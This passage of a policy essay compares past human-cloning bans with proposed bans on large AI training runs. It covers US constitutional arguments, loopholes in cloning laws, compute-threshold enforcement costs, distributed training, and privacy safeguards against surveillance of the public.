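The 2001 Weldon bill also set a civil penalty of at least $1 million for anyone who made money from cloning, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 107-170*.

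Republicans generally wanted to ban cloning both for research and to produce children, while Democrats generally wanted to ban only cloning to produce children, and each side preferred no law to the other's. Opponents of the narrower bills called them "clone-and-kill" laws, because a researcher who made a cloned embryo could only freeze or destroy it. In 2001, Representative James Greenwood, a Republican, proposed an amendment to allow research cloning. The House rejected it by 178 to 249, according to Relias Media's *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet*, and then passed Weldon's bill with the support of 63 Democrats. In 2007, the House rejected a narrower ban by 204 to 213.

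An AI ban could fail in the same way. Two legislators might both want limits on AI, but if one wants to halt all training runs above 10^25 operations and the other wants mandatory safety tests, each might vote against the other's bill.

### Bans in the states and abroad

California passed a five-year moratorium on human cloning in October 1997, and Michigan passed a ban in June 1998. In a 2002 report for Congress, *Substantive Due Process and a Right to Clone*, Shimabukuro counted six states that prohibited reproductive cloning. By 2015, according to The New Atlantis, seven states banned cloning for both reproduction and research, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no cloning law. Oregon had none, and scientists there announced in 2013 that they had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos.

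More than thirty countries had banned both reproductive and research cloning by 2005. Canada's 2004 law forbids anyone to knowingly create a human clone, and Italy forbids creating embryos for research. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 but allows research cloning under licence. Research cloning also divided the United Nations General Assembly in 2005, when it adopted a non-binding declaration calling on members to prohibit all human cloning. Eighty-four countries voted for it, and Britain, India and South Korea voted against.

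Several of the American laws and bills had loopholes. California banned transferring the nucleus of a human cell into a human egg. Three months later, scientists in Wisconsin revealed that cow eggs could host the DNA of other mammals, and the ban did not cover putting a human nucleus into a cow egg. Andrews found the same gap in bills in ten states. Bills in five states banned only the creation of a "genetically identical" person, which would have allowed cloning, because a clone also gets a little DNA from the egg.

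Britain had a similar problem because its 1990 embryo law defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning skips. In November 2001 a judge held that the law didn't cover cloned embryos, and within a month Parliament passed an emergency ban on placing one in a womb. Higher courts later held that the 1990 law did cover cloned embryos.

Like the California law, a compute threshold restricts one route to a dangerous result, and developers may find another. Canada's law avoids this weakness by banning clones made "by using any technique" and defining a clone by its chromosomes, which a laboratory can check. The superintelligence bills also define what they ban by its result, but they have no comparable test.

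Broad wording can also make a ban vulnerable in court. In *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990), a federal court struck down an Illinois ban on embryo experiments, partly because the law didn't define "experimentation" or "therapeutic," leaving doctors to guess what was illegal.

### Is there a right to do research?

Supporters of research cloning argued that the Constitution protects scientific inquiry. In the late 1970s the law professor John Robertson reasoned that if the First Amendment protects the exchange of ideas, it must also protect the research that produces them. An AI developer could make the same argument for a training run meant to show how large models behave.

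Andrews found some support for this view in Supreme Court opinions. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Court compared academic researchers' work to that of the press, and in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923) it said that liberty includes the freedom to "acquire useful knowledge". Neither case helps researchers much. The reporters in *Branzburg* lost and had to testify before grand juries. In *Meyer*, the Court struck down a ban on teaching young children foreign languages, and Shimabukuro pointed out that students acquiring information differ from scientists running experiments. The Court also said in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a case about travel to Cuba, that the right to speak does not include an unrestrained right to gather information.

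Lower courts have considered experiments more directly. In *Wynn v. Scott* (1978) and *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1980), both about research on fetuses, federal courts held that medical researchers have no fundamental right to do their work, so a state needs only a rational reason to restrict it. Shimabukuro noted that the judges gave little explanation for this holding, and the Supreme Court has never confirmed it.

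The American Bar Association, the largest association of American lawyers, voted to oppose any government ban on cloning for medical research. Martindale's *Lawyers oppose ban on cloning* quotes the policy's drafters, who called a complete ban "a direct and serious threat to freedom of scientific inquiry". The vote shows that many lawyers cared about this freedom, but courts do not have to follow the association's policy.

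Another law professor, R. Alta Charo, argued more narrowly that an experiment can be an act of rebellion if it challenges religious or political norms. The New Atlantis replied that conduct counts as expression only if the person means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. A company that trains a model to sell it would fail that test. An activist who publicly trained a model just above the legal limit might pass it and still lose in court, as the draft-card burner did in *O'Brien*.

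### Banning an act and banning knowledge

Andrews accepted that a right of inquiry might exist but thought it wouldn't protect cloning. In her view, the government can't ban research in order to prevent new knowledge, but it can restrict methods that threaten people's rights or safety. Doctors can't experiment on patients without consent, for example, however much they might learn.

One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether the government would still object if scientists learned the same thing by another method. In 2006, for example, scientists discovered how to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. Opponents of research cloning welcomed the discovery, which suggests that they objected to destroying embryos, not to what scientists might learn from stem cells.

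A compute cap would do well on this test. A developer could study any question about AI with runs below the limit, and if it found a way to build an equally capable model with less computing, the cap wouldn't stop it from doing so. A ban on publishing that method would do badly, because its purpose would be to keep people from learning the method.

AI makes the line harder to draw because a training run produces information, in the form of parameters. Researchers might also argue that some abilities appear only in very large models, so a cap prevents anyone from studying them. Embryo researchers could similarly say that they had no other way to answer some of their questions, but the fetal research cases suggest that courts would still let a state restrict the method.

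### Is there a right to have children by cloning?

Would-be parents had a stronger constitutional argument than scientists. The Supreme Court had protected decisions about having children in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), a case about forced sterilisation, and in later cases about contraception and abortion. The court in *Lifchez* extended this protection to fertility treatment. Robertson argued that it should also cover an infertile couple who used cloning to have a biologically related child.

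Andrews disagreed, because cloning copies one person's genes while reproduction mixes the genes of two. NBAC thought it impossible to be certain which view the courts would take. The answer mattered because courts would apply strict scrutiny to a ban that restricted a fundamental right.

The main obstacle to a constitutional right to clone was *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), in which the Supreme Court refused to recognise a right to assisted suicide. The Court said that the due process clauses protect unwritten rights only if they are deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition, and that judges must describe the claimed right carefully. Shimabukuro reported that supporters of cloning pointed to artificial insemination, which dates back to the 1790s, and to the absence of state bans on in vitro fertilisation. Sunstein, writing in 2002, thought the history test defeated the claim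 because America has no tradition of cloning.

Andrews thought a ban on cloned children would survive even strict scrutiny because of the danger to the child. In earlier experiments on cattle, up to 20% of cloned calves died soon after birth. She compared cloning to incest, which the law forbids even when a couple could avoid the genetic risks, because it gives parents excessive power over their children.

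*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) further weakened the claim to a right to clone. The Supreme Court overruled its abortion decisions and applied the history test from *Glucksberg*. The majority said this cast no doubt on the contraception cases, so a couple could still cite those, but they could no longer cite *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which had described protected choices in the broadest terms. *Dobbs* also made a cloning ban easier for the government to defend. Under *Roe v. Wade*, the government's interest in potential life became compelling only when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and Shimabukuro thought this might make it hard to justify a ban by the harm to future children. *Dobbs* recognises a legitimate interest in prenatal life at every stage.

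Reproductive liberty does not directly apply to AI training, but the history test does. A developer claiming an unwritten right to compute might appeal to a long tradition of scientific inquiry or of using one's own machines. Under *Glucksberg*, a judge would probably define the right more narrowly, as a right to train very large AI models, and find no tradition supporting it.

### Should governments forbid research at all?

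Critics of research bans have practical objections that apply even when a ban is constitutional. They argue that:

- legislators understand fast-moving science poorly and write bad definitions;
- researchers can move to another country;
- nobody can predict which useful discoveries a ban will prevent;
- legislatures seldom repeal outdated bans;
- politicians will use a ban to pursue other aims.

The cloning debate gives some support to all of these. State bills used at least 14 different definitions of human cloning, and several seemed to outlaw identical twins but not the technique that produced Dolly. Some stem-cell scientists did move abroad. Dolly's creators were trying to reproduce sheep whose milk contained useful medicines, and few people would have predicted the human cloning debate that followed. In Congress, almost everyone wanted to ban the cloning of children, but supporters of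 a complete ban delayed that narrower one.

AI engineers could move abroad too, but they would need thousands of chips there, and the United States already controls exports of the best ones. The objection about lost discoveries is also weaker for a compute cap, because it would still allow smaller experiments.

Outdated rules are a bigger problem for AI than for cloning, because compute thresholds age quickly. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in animals. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues from the rule until 1996. NBAC recommended a sunset clause, under which a ban expires on a set date or when an expert body says it should. The annual adjustment in the Sanders-Casar bill deals with the same problem but leaves the decision to an official instead of Congress.

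Critics of the proposed cloning bans would rather control harmful uses, limit publication in extreme cases and rely on professional codes. Those measures look less promising for AI because thieves can easily copy a finished model and the First Amendment strongly protects publication.

### How officials would have enforced the bans

Weldon's bill relied on penalties. It created no inspectors and required no reports from laboratories, so officials who suspected someone of cloning would have needed an ordinary search warrant. Greenwood's bill would have let only registered researchers clone embryos, which would at least have given officials a list of laboratories. Neither bill offers a model for the registers, returns and inspections in the British superintelligence draft.

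NBAC thought that the Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992 would help enforce a ban on cloning. The Act requires clinics that handle human eggs and embryos to report their success rates, and it required the federal health department to design an inspection programme for states to adopt. The commission expected that officials could use the reports to identify any clinic that tried cloning. That was optimistic, since a doctor who secretly broke a criminal law could leave the attempt out of the report.

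Private lawsuits wouldn't have exposed many violations either, because the patients most likely to have the right to sue a cloning doctor would be those who had asked for the procedure. University ethics committees review experiments on people, but not every private clinic has to use one.

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration claimed that existing law already gave it authority over cloned children. It told research institutions that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. Andrews doubted that it had this authority, because its guidelines covered heavily altered cells, such as skin grown for burn victims, but didn't require approval when doctors used a patient's own cells for that patient's reproduction. She also asked why the agency had never used the same power over a common fertility treatment in which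 doctors inject sperm into eggs.

The New Atlantis says that the FDA's letter led to no follow-up action. In 2001, however, the agency's investigators visited a laboratory in West Virginia linked to Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, and its head agreed not to attempt cloning in the United States. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced proof. No court ruled on the FDA's authority, and after *Loper Bright* judges would give less weight to the agency's reading of the statute.

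Nobody seems to have been prosecuted under the state bans. Funding conditions had more visible effects. California doesn't allow researchers to pay women more than their expenses for eggs. The Oregon team had paid up to $5,000, so publicly funded laboratories in California couldn't use its cells. A government could similarly refuse to buy any model trained above a compute limit. But the threat of losing public money matters more to a university laboratory than to a privately financed frontier developer.

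### Cloning and AI compared

| | Human cloning | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right claimed | Having children, scientific inquiry | Speech, property, scientific inquiry |
| Harm feared | Death or deformity of the child, damage to family life | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control over AI |
| Commercial demand | Small, mainly from infertile couples | Very large |
| Detectability | Poor, because the work resembles ordinary fertility treatment | Good for now, because of the chips and electricity involved |
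| Dual use | The same technique produces stem cells for medicine | The same chips run ordinary AI services |
| Professional taboo | Strong against cloned children | Weak |

Scientists had direct evidence that cloning was dangerous, because cloned lambs and calves had died. The evidence for the worst harms from AI is less direct. But a cloning accident would mainly hurt one child and perhaps the mother, while an AI accident could hurt people who had nothing to do with the training run. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to act early on AI, even if the probability of an accident is uncertain.

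The taboo against human cloning was strongest among people who had nothing to gain from cloning. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) contacted 32 scientific and professional societies, and most said it was wrong to try cloning a person at that time. The American Medical Association called it unacceptable, but the infertility specialists, who might have sold the service, did not. In AI, the companies that would have to stop training runs under a ban also employ many of the leading experts.

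Someone can also break a taboo without others noticing in time to stop it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Most of his profession considered such editing unacceptable, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission saw advantages in a voluntary moratorium. Biologists had already done this in the 1970s, when they suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while they discussed safety. A voluntary moratorium is also largely immune from constitutional challenge, because the government isn't restricting anyone. AI companies would find it harder to adopt one, since an agreement among competitors to stop work could break competition law.

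Supporters of an AI pause have cited human cloning to answer the objection that only a police state could enforce a pause. One argued in an online exchange that if the world came to believe AGI would probably cause human extinction, a strong taboo would develop, like the one against cloning people. Few of the countries that restrain cloning are police states, and nobody has found a human clone.

One critic thought a lasting taboo on AI was possible but unlikely. Several rich companies are trying to build AGI, and as far as the critic knew, cloning never had backers like that. The rewards of AGI are also larger than those of cloning and would come sooner. Few people feel disgust at a chatbot, and AI chips have many uses that nobody objects to. The critic also guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training an AGI might eventually cost about $1 million,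 and its owner could then copy it.

The supporter replied that a government would at first need to ban only huge concentrations of chips, which would not affect ordinary consumers, and that disgust might grow once AI-controlled robots started taking people's jobs. But the supporter agreed that getting the whole world to see the danger in time was a massive problem and might not happen without a catastrophe.

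The critic is right that AI has commercial backers that human cloning lacked, and this is the most important difference between the two cases. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission thought one of the main benefits of a cloning ban would be to discourage companies before they took a commercial interest. It is too late for a ban to do that for AI, because companies are already invested in it. The critic's claim that cost held back cloning is weaker. A biologist told a reporter in 1997 that at least ten American fertility clinics already had the technology for cloning, so a lack of money probably wasn't stopping them.

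It is also unclear how much the taboo achieved. Cloning people stayed difficult, and scientists who wanted stem cells had a good alternative after 2006. Most American states had no ban, and no clones appeared there either. Cloning therefore shows that a technology can go unused without a police state, but it might have gone unused even without bans.

The supporter's answer about chips works only while dangerous models need a great many of them. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $21 million at the earlier rental price. If the compute needed for the same capability halved every year and prices stayed the same, the cost would fall to about $660,000 after five years:

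$21 million ÷ 2^5 ≈ $660,000

At that price, many more people could afford to train a prohibited model, and officials could no longer find them by watching a few large data centres.

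## Would enforcement require surveillance of the general public?

A ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would not require officials to watch the public today, because only a well-funded organisation can do a run that size. But the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, so a government that wanted to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands for decades would have to keep lowering its threshold. On one central estimate, a model that takes 2,900 chips to train today would take three in about seven years.

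### The case against a lasting ban

Matthew Barnett made the fullest argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from a 2023 debate. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Such a ban could begin as a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its reactors. Barnett expected an AI pause to grow in the same way, because no company can prove that a new model is safe. People worried about their jobs might also campaign to keep it.

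Training would get cheaper over time. Barnett noted that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, the price could return to its old level within about a decade. Better training methods come largely from small experiments and published papers, and stopping those would mean policing what people write. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a global police state was plausibly the only way to maintain a pause for more than a few decades. As an illustration, he quoted a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that officials can monitor.

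In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Adam Thierer (2023) argued that officials would have to watch scientists constantly to tell good uses of research from bad ones, since the same research can have both. Scientists might then give up useful work for fear of losing trade secrets or provoking a regulator. In a post on *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he called authoritarian control of computation and science "a very real existential risk" and the danger from powerful AI a hypothetical one.

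Villasenor made almost the opposite prediction in his Brookings article. He thought the US government clearly would not start Prohibition-style raids and lacked the staff and technical resources to check compliance. He expected it to ask companies and universities to certify that they were obeying, though it would have no easy way to list who had to certify. He wrote that violations would be nearly impossible to detect unless a whistle-blower came forward.

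Together, these predictions imply that a government must choose between a ban that cheats can ignore and one whose enforcement intrudes on everybody. Governments don't yet face that choice for the largest runs, which use thousands of chips and megawatts of electricity. Villasenor's description fits small runs much better.

### Who would hold the power?

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was more worried about licensing. Under licensing, a few companies would have full access to the most powerful models, while everyone else used a restricted service such as a chatbot. The companies could use their models to build better ones, and ambitious people would try to join them, influence them or steal from them. Howard thought the board that granted licences might become the most powerful group in the world. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead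 of its development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban won't make the world totalitarian. The treaties they want would also forbid governments from building superintelligence. They make this case in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

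That is a good answer to Howard if the ban applies to everyone. But the Sanders-Casar bill would follow its pause with charters for approved companies, which is close to the arrangement he feared. A ban that exempted the armed forces or intelligence agencies would be even worse, because the state would keep a technology it denied to its citizens.

Officials could also use their power over AI companies for unrelated purposes. According to *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wouldn't drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A regulator that could refuse Anthropic a training licence could put much more pressure on it to drop those limits.

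### From 29,000 chips to three

At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip performs this many operations in 100 days:

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21

Dividing a threshold by this number gives the chips needed for a 100-day run. The costs below use the earlier rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Threshold (operations) | Chips for 100 days | Rental cost | Who could afford it |
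|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $210 million | Frontier developers and governments |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $21 million | Large companies and well-funded start-ups |
| 10^24 | 290 | $2.1 million | Many ordinary firms and some universities |
| 10^22 | 3 | $21,000 | Anyone who could buy a new car |

For training runs of 10^25 operations or more, officials can concentrate on compute providers and large chip buyers. At 10^24, they would have to deal with many organisations, most of which do nothing dangerous. At 10^22, they would be looking for private individuals whose equipment draws about as much power as an electric kettle.

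One serious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would extend enforcement to the general public. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end 2022 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few households.

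Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit would therefore help enforce the ban but do little to enforce the monitoring rule. To catch unapproved runs just above 10^22, officials would have to look for people with only a few chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course is riskier.

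### How fast the compute needed is falling

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviewed several estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would become cheaper on this schedule:

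| Halving time | Years until it takes 10^24 | Years until it takes 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 8.4 months | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 14.3 months | 4.0 | 11.9 |

These figures leave out improvements in the chips, which would shorten the times further.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, with efficiency improving two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median improvement of about ten times a year, which would bring 10^25 down to 10^22 in three years. But its estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, and it called the method quite unreliable.

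Progress at home may also be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods have helped large runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000 times, but the gain for runs of about 10^16 operations may have been only 20 times. Those runs are far smaller than any in the table, so they don't give a rate for a run of 10^22 operations, but they suggest that a trend measured on large runs may weaken before it reaches three chips.

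Enforcement wouldn't necessarily require monitoring people's homes, even as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year, from the most advanced level, which gets more expensive as companies compete. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A law that covered only the largest runs at any given time would therefore continue to apply to only a few companies.

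A ban on superintelligence is harder to maintain because it is meant to keep a capability from existing at all. If Congress left the threshold at 10^25, officials would have no reason to search homes, but the ban would gradually stop working as training methods improved. If Congress kept lowering the threshold to compensate, enforcement would move from data centres to small firms and then to private individuals. The British draft has no threshold, so its main offence would already apply to somebody working at home.

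Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They say a ban today needn't be invasive, because cutting-edge training takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips. But they also say that if chips and methods keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years. In *Why a research ban?*, they concede that if powerful AI became trainable on consumer hardware, the measures against it "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly".

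They propose to stop the improvement by also banning the publication of better algorithms. They think this would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. But to find that 0.1%, officials would have to learn what researchers were telling each other in private. The ban would therefore reduce the need to monitor home computers but increase the need to monitor scientists. In the United States, it would also raise First Amendment problems.

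### Training over the internet

A second trend, training models across many personal computers, could extend enforcement to private individuals sooner. Howard claimed in 2023 that compute limits were already impossible to enforce, because people could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues still described this kind of training as technically infeasible.

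Howard now has a better case. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion word fragments in 40 days. The 330 machines that contributed were mostly consumer hardware on ordinary internet connections, and they joined and left throughout. The formula from the first section gives the size of the run:

6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations

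A larger run, *Covenant-72B* (2026), also let participants come and go. Training its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion word fragments took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which about 140 data-centre chips could do in 100 days. The run is therefore stronger evidence that training can be done without a single large site than that it can be done at home.

For now, the bottleneck that makes compute useful to regulators still exists, although *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that decentralised training directly undermines it. The *Agora* run would have to be about 390 times larger to reach 10^25 operations. If contributors supplied compute at the same average rate, a 100-day run of that size would need about 51,000 of them. An organiser could hardly recruit so many strangers without the police noticing, and an officer could join as a contributor.

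Distributed training complicates the wording of a ban. Each machine in the *Agora* run held only part of the model, and nobody had all of it. A law that applied only to people who possess a banned model, or who personally exceed the threshold, would miss every contributor. Congress could make the organiser responsible for the total and punish contributors only if they knew the run was illegal. The *Agora* run had an identifiable organiser, because Pluralis, the company behind it, hosted services that monitored the run.

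### At the front door

The law protects homes much more strongly than data centres. The British draft's inspection power doesn't extend to private homes, so officials would need some other legal authority to inspect one, usually a warrant.

In *Camara*, the Supreme Court allowed routine home inspections under warrants that are easier to get than criminal ones, partly because the housing inspectors weren't looking for evidence of crime. An official searching a home for a training run punishable by prison would be looking for such evidence, and would therefore need a criminal warrant for each home, based on probable cause. Owning a powerful graphics card wouldn't establish probable cause, because millions of gamers own one.

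Remote monitoring of homes would also be harder to justify. *Kyllo* and *Naperville*, the cases on heat and electricity readings, apply much more strongly to a household than to a data centre. So does *Carpenter*, the phone location case, because a home computer, like a phone, produces revealing records and is hard to manage without in modern life. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest, because a phone can hold so much of its owner's private life.

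A law requiring every home computer to report its calculations to the government would therefore face serious constitutional objections. It might also be unnecessary. Police who learned of an illegal distributed run could join it, record the other participants' internet addresses, obtain names from internet companies and ask a judge for warrants to search particular homes. Police already use this method to investigate people who share images of child abuse. Several federal appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses, although those rulings came before *Chatrie*.

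### Lawful but unwise

Some methods might survive a court challenge and still be a bad idea, because courts would mostly consider whether a method is legal, not whether it is worthwhile. Under the third-party doctrine, Congress could probably make shops report the name of everyone who buys a powerful graphics card. Each report would be short and come from the shop's own records, but together the reports would give the government a list of millions of gamers, film editors and scientists, few of whom would ever train a language model.

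Scott Alexander doubted that governments would get as far as surveillance of the general public. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he called it silly to worry that a pause would lead to world dictatorship, because ambitious treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. He argued that people would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers, so he expected any pause to be temporary.

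This prediction is reasonable for surveillance that the public knows about, but governments don't always disclose it. From 2006, the National Security Agency relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Most people learned of this only from leaked documents in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. Public opposition helped to stop the collection, but only nine years after it began.

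### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to limit what the law covers. Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing and chips not designed for AI. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Congress could write this exclusion into the statute and set a minimum threshold that the regulator can't lower. The Sanders-Casar bill would let a cabinet secretary adjust its threshold every year. Without a minimum, that official could extend the law from large companies to small firms.

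If the compute needed to train dangerous models keeps falling, this safeguard's fixed minimum will eventually leave some of them outside the law. Sastry and colleagues accept that, and suggest using the time a compute limit provides to build defences against models that such limits can't control. Somebody who thinks one such model could kill everyone will not accept that answer, and this is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides.

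Limiting how the regulator uses compute records would hinder enforcement less than limiting which records it collects. Congress could forbid the regulator to share the records with tax, immigration or police officials, except to investigate illegal training runs. A later Congress could remove the restriction, but it would have to do so openly. Limits on data would not stop an official from threatening to withhold a licence over an unrelated dispute, so the statute also needs to list every permitted reason for refusal and let applicants challenge one quickly in court.

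An expiry date makes supporters of a power justify it again, but it is a fairly weak check on its own. Congress renewed section 215 repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020. Barnett's point about proving safety suggests that lawmakers would renew an AI ban by default too. Villasenor added that companies couldn't plan their hiring or research during a debate over an extension. Congress could reduce both problems by giving the intrusive powers shorter terms than the ban and requiring evidence of each power's results before renewing it.

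Someone outside the regulator has to supply that evidence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the phone programme in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving too few for a quorum. An AI law shouldn't depend on a single watchdog that a president can disable. Congress could also give its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office access, and judges could review individual orders.

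Public reports would let outsiders check the regulator's work. The regulator could publish, without naming companies, how many customers providers had reported, how many sites inspectors had entered and how many illegal training runs they had found. It should also break down inspections by the size of the site, so that Congress could see whether they were spreading from data centres to small firms before they reached anyone's home.
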